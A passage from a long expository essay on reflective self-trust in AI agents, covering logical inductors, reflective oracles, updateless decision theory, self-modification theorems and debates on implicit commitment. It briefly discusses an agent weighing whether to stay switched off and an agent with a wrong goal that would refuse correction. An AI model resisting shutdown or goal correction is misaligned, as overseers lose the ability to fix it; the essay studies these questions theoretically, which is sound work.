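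Probabilistic beliefs can also give the register agent a reason to refuse the guaranteed 15 for staying switched off, which a rule for acting on proofs could not. Suppose that its program will write a pair of numbers tomorrow, and only a pair that it then considers more than 0.999 likely to be right. A right pair scores 20 and a wrong pair loses 1,000. If the agent trusts tomorrow's probability, it expects a score of at least 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 1,000, or 18.98, so it should refuse the 15. With a threshold of 0.99, the minimum expected score would be only 9.8, and self-trust alone would not justify refusing.

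Besides the theorem, that calculation assumes that the agent maximises its expected score, but Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not make decisions. It also relies on the fact that the agent's actions don't affect the sum or product of two numbers. When the truth of a sentence depends on the agent's choice, as it did for the self-driving car, the agent may still choose the worse option even if its probability for the sentence is trustworthy.

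Moreover, the theorem describes the long run. On the strong reading, a logical inductor's beliefs about its later beliefs eventually come to support its present ones, approximately. But someone could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, and the known bounds on how soon its good properties appear are poor. An agent that has to act on day 12 therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether its beliefs have reached that point.

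### Programs that can ask about their own output

A deterministic program that always outputs the opposite of what it predicts about itself cannot predict itself correctly. Allowing it to be random removes the contradiction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe exactly how the oracles in the procrastination paradox work. A program can flip coins and ask the oracle questions of the form (M, p): is the probability that program M, which may consult the oracle too, outputs 1 greater than p? For every M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys these rules:

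- if the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers 1;
- if it is less than p, the oracle always answers 0;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, a contradiction. Answering 1 less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. If the oracle answers 1 exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to randomise. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the same value that the 2013 principle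 gives V.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that obeys the rules for all such programs at once. No ordinary program can fully replace the oracle, even with coin flips. But they show how to build a game whose equilibria give suitable answers to a finite set of questions, provided the programs involved ask only questions from that set and only a limited number of times. One can then find the answers with any method for solving games.

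Randomising keeps self-prediction consistent, but an accurate prediction is no evidence that the program does anything good. A program could ask the same question about itself and do whatever the oracle predicts. The oracle may then always answer 1 or always answer 0, and it will be right either way. If 1 stands for writing 6 and 2 to the registers and 0 for writing 5 and 1, the agent could know exactly what it will do and still lose 1,000. The agents that wait forever in the procrastination paradox are in a similar position.

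Fallenstein and colleagues get sensible actions from the oracle by adding causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with these payoffs rescaled to 1 and 0.75. The agent uses a second program that works out what would happen under each action and outputs 1 with probability 0.5 plus half the advantage of action 1 over action 0. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 1), or 0.375. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 0.5, then takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if it is 0. The oracle must answer 0, so the agent takes the $20. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly 0.5 and the agent could take either.

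The same method works when the world contains other agents that consult the oracle, even if they are trying to predict the first one. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's choice with certainty, one of them would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time, as ordinary game theory recommends, and correctly expects the other to do the same. Each agent's action is then a best response to correct probabilities about the others. But these beliefs license the agent's action only because its designers gave it a measure of how good each outcome is and a program that works out what each action would cause, including the actions it does not take.

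## Decision rules that approve of themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues' reflective oracles gave agents correct beliefs about themselves, and the agents used causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, to act on those beliefs. In some situations, an agent that follows this theory would pay a large sum to stop following it, even if all its beliefs were correct.

### How causal decision theory rejects itself

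In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already put the million in B if it predicted that the player would take only B, and left B empty otherwise. Its predictions are correct for 99 per cent of players who take only B and 99 per cent of those who take both.

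The contents of B are fixed before the player chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking B alone, whether B is full or empty, so a player who follows causal decision theory takes both. Players who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, while those who take only B average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

Now suppose the agent learns of the game a day early, before the predictor has examined it, and can rewrite its own program. Rewriting it does affect what the boxes will contain, because the predictor will examine the new code. By causal reasoning, keeping the old program is worth $11,000 and installing one that takes only B is worth $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the change. With these prizes, the change raises the agent's expected winnings whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

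Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon. Its new code can influence a predictor that examines it at one o'clock, but not one that examined it at eleven. So the agent installs a peculiar replacement program, which takes only B if the prediction came after noon and both boxes if it came before. Even if the two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same prizes, the new program will collect about $990,000 from the later one and $11,000 from the earlier one.

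Causal decision theory fails only part of the demand for reflective trust. In Newcomb's problem, once the boxes are filled, an agent that follows the theory and examines its own program finds that its beliefs license taking both boxes, so it trusts that action. But it would have rejected the same program the day before, when the boxes had not yet been filled.

### Rewarding irrationality

The LessWrong contributor radical_negative_one writes in *Reflective Decision Theory* that the dominant view among decision theorists is that taking both boxes is rational and that the predictor rewards irrational agents. On this view, the agent's wish to rewrite itself is not evidence against its decision theory. If a billionaire paid a million dollars to anyone who believed that 5 + 1 = 8, a rational agent might well try to acquire that belief, but this would not be evidence against arithmetic.

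The usual reply is that the billionaire's offer is unfair in a way that Newcomb's problem is not. Demski and colleagues call a problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is. A fair problem can penalize agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. The billionaire pays agents for holding a belief, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to their choice and will fill B for any program that would take only B, however the program arrives at that choice.

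Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* turns this into a definition. A decision problem may depend on what the agent's decision procedure outputs in any situation, but not on the procedure's source code. This allows Newcomb's problem if the predictor only runs the procedure, but excludes the billionaire's offer.

The essay adds that the beliefs given to the agent should match the facts. In the Smoking Lesion, a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If agents that follow causal decision theory always smoke, smoking gives such an agent no evidence about whether it has the gene. The statistics in the story are therefore wrong for that agent, and the example isn't a fair objection to its decision theory.

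A defender of causal decision theory can accept that the predictor ignores how the agent thinks and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the predictor places the money before the agent acts, based on what it predicts the agent would do. On this view, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends solely on the effects of the action itself. The appeal to fairness answers the charge that, for any decision theory, some environment could punish it, but the two sides still disagree about whether a fair environment may respond to predictions of behaviour.

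### Choosing as one would have wished to commit

An agent that uses evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news would be that it had taken them. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that B is full, and it has no reason to rewrite itself beforehand. It does have a reason to rewrite itself in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009.

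Omega, the customary name for a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads. Paying now would lose $10 and gain nothing, so agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay on heads has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, while one that would refuse has an expected gain of zero. Given the chance before the toss, agents that follow either theory would therefore rewrite themselves to pay.

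An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in the same year, pays the $10. It chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in. It evaluates actions using its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything, so seeing heads doesn't reduce the weight it gives the tails case. Because it already acts as it would have committed to act, it should have no need to rewrite itself.

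UDT can still use evidence. In a variant that Demski and colleagues describe, the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. After ten practice tosses that all land heads, the chance of another head is 11/12. If on tails Omega asks only what the agent would have done after those same ten tosses, paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, a loss of about 83 cents, so UDT refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT pays even after ten heads.

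*Coherent Care* concedes that UDT needs a prior that the problem itself doesn't provide, whereas the causal and evidential theories need only the agent's present beliefs (plus, for the causal theory, information about causes). The essay also discusses a possible compromise, in which the older theories are used to judge actions and UDT is used to judge policies. Demski rejects it, arguing that an agent's decisions belong together, so good advice shouldn't set one against another.

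### Two versions, two buttons

A policy π is a table that gives an action π(o) for every observation o. Let π* be the agent's actual policy, u its score, and E its expectation under the prior. In Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, the agent fills in the table one entry at a time, while in his second, UDT 1.1, it chooses the whole table at once.

Under UDT 1.0, π*(o) is the action a for which E(u | π*(o) = a) is highest. Under UDT 1.1, π* is the policy π for which E(u | π* = π) is highest.

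The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and one of each pays nothing.

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible tables and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 chooses each press separately and has to guess the other one. If it assigns an 80 per cent chance to the other press being red, whatever it does now, then pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. It does the same whenever that chance exceeds two thirds. If the agent weren't told which round it was in, the two presses would share a single table entry, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

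An agent using UDT 1.0 would also want to rewrite itself here. Pressing green and rewriting itself to press green again would be worth $10, if it could do so, compared with $4 for its best press without rewriting.

### Self-modification as forced entries

*Understanding Trust* examines the conditions under which UDT would not modify itself. In its formal model, one decision trusts another if the agent, when making the first, does not prefer to change the second.

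The model treats self-modification as an action that forces particular entries in the agent's table. Every such action has a lookalike, which appears the same to any onlooker but forces no entries. If a robot can resolder its circuits, for example, the lookalike is to move the iron in the same way without changing them. To find a policy's effective behaviour, one replaces a self-modifying action with its lookalike, writes in the entries it would have forced, and repeats until no self-modifying actions remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and gives a single result, which excludes self-modifications that undo one another for ever.

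The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that the agent expects the same score from any two policies with the same effective behaviour. So the agent believes that its environment rewards its behaviour regardless of whether that behaviour results from choice or rewiring.

Theorem 1 follows directly for UDT 1.1, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same effective behaviour, and so the same expected score, as some policy without it. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it is indifferent, a tie-break could lead it to do so, but its outward behaviour would be the same.

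The proof is correct, but it involves very little trust, because a single calculation has already fixed every entry and no decision has to rely on another. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no realistic agent could choose its whole policy in advance. They want a result that satisfies the Vingean principle, which requires that an agent be able to approve later decisions it cannot predict.

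UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it may still have good reason to rewrite itself, as the buttons example shows. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's entries, judged singly, must also look at least as good as the agent's corresponding entry.

Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly preferred a self-modifying action at some observation, so that its policy contained that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the policy is equally good. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's action at that observation, which involves no self-modification, looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference. This proof also works, but, as the paper acknowledges, Policy Coordination comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions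 are good, so the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could come to believe that they are.

### An agent that knows its own rule

Theorem 3 replaces that assumption with the agent's beliefs about how it decides. It concerns UDT 1.0 and makes five assumptions. "Argmax" means the option that scores highest.

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action forces exactly one entry, for a different observation, and the forced action is not itself self-modifying.
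- Fine-Grained Fairness: the agent values a self-modifying action exactly as it values the lookalike combined with the forced entry already being in its policy.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent can find the best pair of actions for two observations, or it can be told only that its second action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". With the best first action, it must expect at least as much from that description as from the best pair named outright.
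- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the second action which looks best by itself is the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that, for every observation, it takes whichever action the UDT 1.0 rule selects.

The button problem is small enough to work through the proof step by step. Here the self-modifying action is to press green and rewire the second press to green. The lookalike is to press green and only pretend to rewire. Each line of the table gives an amount the agent expects, which should, according to the proof, be at least as large as the amount on the line before. The last two columns give the amounts for an agent that is certain its second press will be green and for one that is 80 per cent sure of this whatever it presses first.

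| Line | What the agent values | Relation to the line before | Certain | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressing green and rewiring | | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | Pressing green, given that the second press is green | Equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | The best first press, given that the second is green | At least as large, since green is an option | $10 | $10 |
| 4 | The best pair of presses | At least as large, since it includes line 3 | $10 | $10 |
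| 5 | The best first press, given that the second is "whichever belongs to the best pair" | At least as large, by Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 | $8 |
| 6 | The best first press, given that the second is "whichever looks best by itself" | Equal, by Action Coordination | $10 | $8 |
| 7 | The best first press | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $10 | $8 |

If all five assumptions hold, line 7 is at least as large as line 1. The agent then has an ordinary action that is at least as good as the self-modifying one, so it does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The logic is sound, although the published proof cites two of the assumptions by different names from the ones it gave them.

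Line 7 relies on Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Without it, the agent has a value for following its second press "if the rule selects it", but no reason to think the rule will determine what it does. Because the agent knows that its own program applies the rule, it can drop the condition. This is an example of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for, since a belief about how the agent is built helps to license its later action. The belief is also general, because the agent knows that its action will be the rule's choice without needing to know which action that is.

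The register agent also knew its own rule, but it couldn't infer that what it proved was true. Similarly, the agent here needs a further assumption to get from "my rule ranks this action highest" to "this action is worth as much as the best one I can name". Faith in Joint Argmax allows that inference, playing the role that the soundness schema would have played for the proof-based agent. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such faith for an agent that reasons with probabilities, but Theorem 3 assumes it without showing how the agent could get it.

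### How strong the assumptions are

Demski and colleagues admit that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. It requires the agent to know or overestimate how valuable its later action will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

For an agent with coherent probabilities, the assumption is stronger still. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure together imply that the agent is certain its second action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", so conditioning on this doesn't change its probabilities. The expected value of a first action is then an average over the second actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities. This average can equal the highest value only if all the weight is on actions that have that value. In the last column of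 the table, a 20 per cent chance of red lowers the average to $8. The agent would press green both times, but it would still rather rewire itself because it isn't sure of that.

So a coherent agent that meets all five assumptions must be certain that, if it takes the best action now, it will take one of the best actions later. If only one second action is best, it must be certain that it will take that one. The agent can have this certainty without knowing in advance what it will do. For example, an agent that expects its two presses to match can be unsure which button it will press and still be certain that if it presses green now, it will press green later. But the theorem allows much less uncertainty about later actions than its general statement of the decision rule suggests.

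Certainty also makes it harder for the agent to compare its options. If it gives a second red press a probability of zero, the expected value of that press is undefined under the usual formula for conditional expectations. The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that every action has some probability. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* reports that exploration breaks an argument of this type, because an agent that explores does not always take the action with the highest expected value. If the agent presses red in 1 per cent of second rounds to explore, pressing green now is worth $9.90 and rewiring is worth $10.

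An agent whose probabilities are not fully coherent could satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax without knowing its later action. It could also satisfy it by overrating its later choices, and it would then leave its program alone even if those choices were bad. Theorem 3 shows only that the agent doesn't want to change itself. Its expectations would have to be accurate for it to be right not to want this.

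Fine-Grained Fairness can fail too, even when nobody punishes the agent for the way it thinks. In the Smoking Lesion, for example, the gene might affect ordinary choices about smoking but not decisions to rewire oneself. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence of having the gene, but rewiring oneself to smoke would not. An agent that likes smoking and evaluates actions as UDT 1.0 does may therefore refuse to choose smoking but willingly rewire itself to smoke.

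An appendix to *Understanding Trust* proves a variant with a simpler form of faith that concerns one action at a time. The variant also requires the agent to be certain that learning any other entry in its table would not change its best choice. The proof is shorter, and it shows that a self-modifying action is never better than its lookalike. But this coordination assumption is stricter than the main text's, and it fails even for an agent that expects green and presses green, because the agent would switch to red if it learned that its other press was red. The version in the main text allows for this.

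### Agents that cannot finish the calculation

Theorem 3 describes an agent that knows its rule but not the rule's output. With unlimited computing power, the agent could apply the rule and learn the output. The theorem is therefore most interesting for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations, and the paper identifies a proper treatment of such agents as the main remaining task. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. The self-describing probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors would supply these expectations, but no program can compute those probabilities.

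Logical inductors are computable, but UDT acts on a prior, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost arbitrary. An agent that kept every commitment it would have made on day 1 would be bound by judgments it formed after very little computation. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to treat later calculations as UDT treats the practice tosses, using the results unless it has a good reason to disregard them. They have not found a way to guarantee this.

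It is also unclear what such an agent observes. It learns by thinking as well as by looking, so its observation has to include its entire state of belief. But on any given day a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence that has a price. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions of this kind would allow a version of the theorem for UDT 1.0.

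### Making the faith approximate

Demski followed *Understanding Trust* with a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he calls the second paper an incremental improvement. In his writing notes (abramdemski, 2025), he credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the button example, if the agent could leave itself a note after the first press, the second press would no longer depend on a guess. Demski adds that his first informal sketch of the proof was wrong.

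A set of unsigned notes from 2026 deals directly with Faith in Joint Argmax. The notes appear on the personal website of Ed, who describes himself in *Welcome to my digital garden!* as a mathematics PhD student researching AI alignment and quantitative finance. He is probably Eduard Kapelko, since he lists a project that matches the experiment on a small language model in Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

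The first result in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the faith to fall short by some amount ε, meaning that the agent may expect up to ε less from "whichever action belongs to the best pair" than from the best pair itself. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the assumption only once, between lines 4 and 5, and the later steps are exact equalities. The error therefore does not grow, and the agent prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. This matches the button example, where the agent that is 80 per cent sure of green has a shortfall of $2 and would pay exactly $2 to rewire itself.

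Errors in the next two steps add up in the same way. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent gives Action Coordination a 1 per cent chance of failing under each of the conditions in lines 5 and 6. This adds at most 0.02 to the agent's preference for self-modification. The argument is correct, and it makes the theorem more useful, because it shows that an agent with slight doubts about itself has at most a slight preference for self-modification.

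An agent with a large shortfall still strongly wants to change, so the notes also argue that the shortfall shrinks with experience. If an agent faces the same decision repeatedly, tests its estimates against the rewards it gets, and meets some further conditions on its beliefs, its average shortfall tends to zero. If the best pair of actions is clearly better than all others, the agent ends up choosing it in nearly every round. This fits the earlier point about averages, since the agent trusts its later action more as that action becomes predictable.

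The theorem also needs a condition on how the agent's decisions are related. In one version, the probability of each action at one observation must not depend on the action taken at the other, which excludes the agent that expects its two presses to match. In another, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. The earlier argument failed with exploration because each random press gave the agent a small reason to rewire itself. In this version, the random presses become so rare that they no longer affect the average.

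However, an average can hide exceptions. Suppose an agent prefers by $2 to rewire itself in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and has no such preference in any other round. By round 1,000 its average preference is less than a cent and keeps falling towards zero, but there will always be later rounds in which it would rewire itself. The averages give no guarantee for a decision that comes only once, and the notes acknowledge that an agent that acts only once cannot use the version with exploration.

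All of these results still assume Limited Self-Modification, so the agent can force one entry in its table but must leave the rest of its program unchanged. Demski and colleagues expect that one can relax this assumption a good deal, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes infinitely many of its future decisions at once will never have seen all the consequences. The 2026 notes describe a related difficulty. Their proofs use one set of prices to value both the old program and the modified one, but a successor that did its own learning would have its own prices.

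## Whether a rational agent ought to meet the demand

Agents have come closer to reflective trust only with serious drawbacks, such as a false theorem about set theory or an assumption that already contains most of the trust it was meant to explain. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on what is wrong with an agent that cannot vouch for its own program. According to some arguments, such an agent is irrational because it fails to accept something it is already committed to. According to another, it has no reason to go on thinking.

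### From each statement to all of them

Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, gave a very general argument in 2005, eight years before his paper on self-modifying machines. It applies to any rational person A and any set S of statements:

1. We can show that A would accept every statement in S.
2. A can follow our demonstration, so A can see this too.
3. Someone who sees that he would accept every statement in S should also accept that S is consistent.
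4. So A accepts something that goes beyond S, and S was not a complete list of what A would accept.

Weaver was arguing about predicativism, the view that mathematicians should build sets using only what they have already constructed. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had each concluded that a predicativist can justify every ordinal smaller than Γ<sub>0</sub>, but not Γ<sub>0</sub> itself. Γ<sub>0</sub> is the limit of a sequence of smaller ordinals, and the step from each to the next is essentially the same. Weaver objects that anyone who can take the step once and understands induction should conclude that the whole sequence is legitimate, and so reach Γ<sub>0</sub>. Defenders of Feferman and Schütte's conclusion have to say that we can see that the predicativist would accept each proof, but that he cannot see this himself.

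Weaver considers several ways to resist the argument. A finitist, who rejects completed infinities, may not recognise an infinite S as a legitimate set. A's language may be unable to express the consistency of S, or A may fail to see that S as a whole is valid because of some peculiarity in his beliefs. Or A may see that he would accept each statement in S but still be unable to accept them all. Weaver's 2013 theorem implies that every consistent proof-based agent is in this last position, although he found it difficult to imagine plausible beliefs that would leave someone in it. For some general statements, the agent's theory proves that it proves every case but does not prove that every case holds.

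The two results are compatible if the 2005 argument is about people and formal systems rather than programs. That argument gives a reason to doubt that any fixed system captures everything a thoughtful person would accept. A program that accepts only the theorems of T cannot take step 3 when S is T. If rationality requires that step, no consistent agent of this kind is rational, and the fault lies with the designer who equated its beliefs with theorems.

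Weaver also applies the argument to rules. In the logician Georg Kreisel's account, once a predicativist has proved that an ordinal is legitimate, he may rely on anything provable in a certain theory associated with that ordinal. Weaver asks why someone who may always make this inference would not accept the general statement that the inference is correct, which would take him to Γ<sub>0</sub>. This refusal looks odd in a person but is ordinary in a program, which can follow a rule without holding any belief about it. Weaver's later machine acts on □A in this way, although it cannot assert □A → A.

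### What accepting a theory commits one to

Logicians have made a similar case about theories. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) formulates the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts a formal system is implicitly committed to further resources that the system lacks. Feferman took these resources to include soundness principles, which is why he studied the progression from T to T+1 and beyond. If he was right, an agent that reasons in T but withholds judgment on T's soundness is failing to accept something it is already committed to.

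In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive this from two modest principles, invariance and reflection. Under invariance, two theories with the same theorems carry the same commitments if a fast mechanical procedure turns proofs in either theory into proofs in the other, and a weak arithmetic can verify this. Under reflection, if a weak arithmetic proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then anyone who accepts the theory is committed to the statement that A(n) holds for every n.

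Neither principle demands much by itself. Invariance alone would allow a theory to carry no commitments beyond its own content. For theories like PA, the general statements that Reflection alone supplies would prove nothing new. Together, though, they yield soundness:

1. Choose any property φ. For each pair of numbers p and n, take the sentence "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)".
2. T proves every one of these sentences. A finite calculation settles whether p codes such a proof. If it does, T proves φ(n). If it doesn't, T proves that the condition is false.
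3. Add all of these sentences to T as axioms, and call the result T′. Because T could already prove them, T′ has the same theorems as T, so by Invariance it has the same commitments.
4. By Reflection, T′ carries a commitment to the general statement that, for every p and n, if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n).
5. So T carries that commitment too. Since φ was arbitrary, T carries a commitment to its whole soundness schema, in the version with number variables.

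Step 4 of the derivation goes from each case to all cases, an inference that a theory's own rules do not allow. Łełyk and Nicolai also show that T's theorems together with the consequences of the schema satisfy both principles, so the principles require nothing more until one applies them again to T+1.

Walter Dean objected that some positions are epistemically stable, meaning that a coherent rationale supports accepting a theory without obliging anyone to accept anything stronger. Nicolai and Piazza discuss his two examples. William Tait identified finitary mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic, which has much less induction than PA. Even the soundness schema for a fragment of this theory is equivalent, given that fragment, to PA's full principle of induction. A finitist who accepted the schema would therefore have to accept the induction that he had rejected as not finitary. Daniel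 Isaacson gives PA a similar status. On his view, PA captures the arithmetical truths that we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers, while Goodstein's theorem involves hidden infinitary concepts.

Nicolai and Piazza respond by dividing the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a theory must accept a fixed core, which includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. Whether they must also accept the soundness schema depends on why they accepted the theory. A finitist can accept the core, because it need not prove any new sentence of arithmetic. For the same reason, the core wouldn't help the register agent. The instances of □φ → φ that the agent lacks are sentences of arithmetic that T cannot prove.

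A different reply limits the thesis to theories that are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Brauer (2022) argues in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that someone who is certain of a theory's axioms in this sense cannot have grounds to doubt □φ → φ. Such grounds would require a plausible scenario in which φ follows from the axioms but is false. Some axiom would then be false too, and the person has no grounds to think that any of them is. Brauer also requires the person to have a description of the theory and to recognise it as describing what they accept. According to Brauer, the finitist has no such description, so Tait's case falls outside the thesis. Isaacson's case does defeat the thesis in its fully general form.

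An agent that has read its own code has the kind of description Brauer asks for. If its axioms are certain, then by his argument it can be certain of their soundness. But this justification is not a proof in T. To use it, the agent would need a second way of forming beliefs, which is in effect a move to T+1, and the same argument would then apply to the larger set of beliefs.

Honouring all of these commitments can also lead to contradiction. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) starts from PA with a truth predicate that can be applied to every sentence, including those that contain it, and that respects "not", "and" and "for every". This system proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. Halbach adds the statement that everything the system proves is true, then the same statement about the enlarged system, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true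 sentences of arithmetic, and so do all the stages combined. But adding the statement for the combined system produces a contradiction, so anyone who accepted the starting system and honoured every commitment would end up accepting every sentence.

Halbach grants that one can dispute whether the starting system was reasonable. He suspects that implicit commitment "is a delusion". People readily assume that some structure fits their theory, or borrow a theory of truth for it. They build an informal soundness proof from what they borrowed, then forget that they borrowed it. This plausibly explains why an outside observer finds PA+1 obvious. It shows only that the observer's reasons come from outside PA, not that the observer is wrong about PA.

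On the weak reading of reflective trust, an agent might use T as a tool, with no view about whether T is true. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that even this use carries some commitments, although weaker ones than accepting a theory as a foundation. For example, the register agent's conduct makes sense only if T is right about sums, products and the hardware, but T could be wrong about hydras without harming the agent.

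### A reason to go on thinking

Another argument for the demand starts from an agent's actions. An agent copies itself, speeds itself up or spends another hour thinking because it expects more of its reasoning to bring better results. It can expect this only if it believes its conclusions tend to be true. If they were no better than chance, an extra copy would waste resources and might do harm. So an agent that lacks this belief has no reason to copy or improve itself, or even to keep itself running.

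*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* gives the example of an AI that relies on a deduction engine, a program that proves statements. The AI could save energy by replacing the engine with a program that evaluates statements almost at random. People would refuse a similar exchange because they think their deductions are probably true. By Löb's theorem, the engine cannot prove the corresponding statement about itself.

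One commenter answered that a rational agent doesn't have to meet the demand. The AI can deduce that if it replaced the engine, its later decisions would be random and seldom the best available, so it keeps the engine. Its trust consists in the way it makes decisions. The author replied with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a nickel while the other kills whoever opens it. To value the engine for such choices, the AI must prove "if the engine says that box A is better, then box A is better", but it can prove this only if it already proves that box A is better. The commenter asked why the AI may simply deduce the consequences when it chooses between boxes, yet must first establish that deduction is useful when it chooses between deducing and guessing.

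The answer depends on what the AI knows when it decides. If the boxes are in front of it, it can work out that box A is better, that the engine will output that answer, and that a random guess would be wrong half the time. It doesn't need general trust in the engine. If it will see the boxes only tomorrow, it has to judge an engine whose output it doesn't yet know, and then the author is right. A further comment describes an asymmetry that may still help. A consistent engine cannot prove that it proves false statements, but it can prove that a random evaluator does. A designer could tell the AI to prefer a method with no proven faults. That rule would keep the engine, but it wouldn't justify paying to build a second copy, because not building one has no proven faults either.

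How much self-trust an agent needs depends on the stakes. The post suggests that the agent should believe it is approximately calibrated, meaning that if it will believe a statement with probability p, the chance that the statement is true is within 0.01 of p. A reader objected that such an agent might always enter the lottery, because it could give itself a half per cent chance of winning. The reply was that the margin allows an error of that size but doesn't require one. Even so, a margin of 0.01 is too wide to give the register agent a reason to refuse the guaranteed 15 for staying switched off.

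The argument from self-improvement therefore shows that self-trust is useful to an agent that reasons well. An agent that reasons badly *should* lose interest in copying itself, and an agent can't use the argument to determine which kind it is.

### Self-approval comes cheap

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving every instance of its own soundness schema, but an inconsistent theory proves them all because it proves every sentence. If designers tested proof-based agents by requiring them to prove their own soundness, only the inconsistent agents would pass. The self-licensing criterion C had a similar defect, since it approved every action on the list.

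Consistent agents can also approve of themselves for bad reasons. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* describes features that come in different versions, where an agent with any one version would choose to keep it. We therefore can't use reflection to choose between the versions. Goals are the standard example. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that to happen. An agent that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about people.

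The practical worry is that an agent won't correct such errors on its own. An agent that misunderstands general relativity, loses at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin has a reason to fix the fault, because the fault keeps it from getting what it wants. An agent with a wrong goal has no such reason, because the goal doesn't interfere with its own pursuit. Arbital suggests that the same holds for decision theories. The peculiar program that a causal decision theorist installs at noon, which takes one box only if the prediction was made after noon, seems to be stable under reflection, and so does updateless decision theory.

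The same may hold for prior probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $5 and promises a reward so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs the $5. An agent whose prior leads it to pay will, by default, want its copies to have that prior, or that prior updated on evidence. Learning more about other subjects won't necessarily change this.

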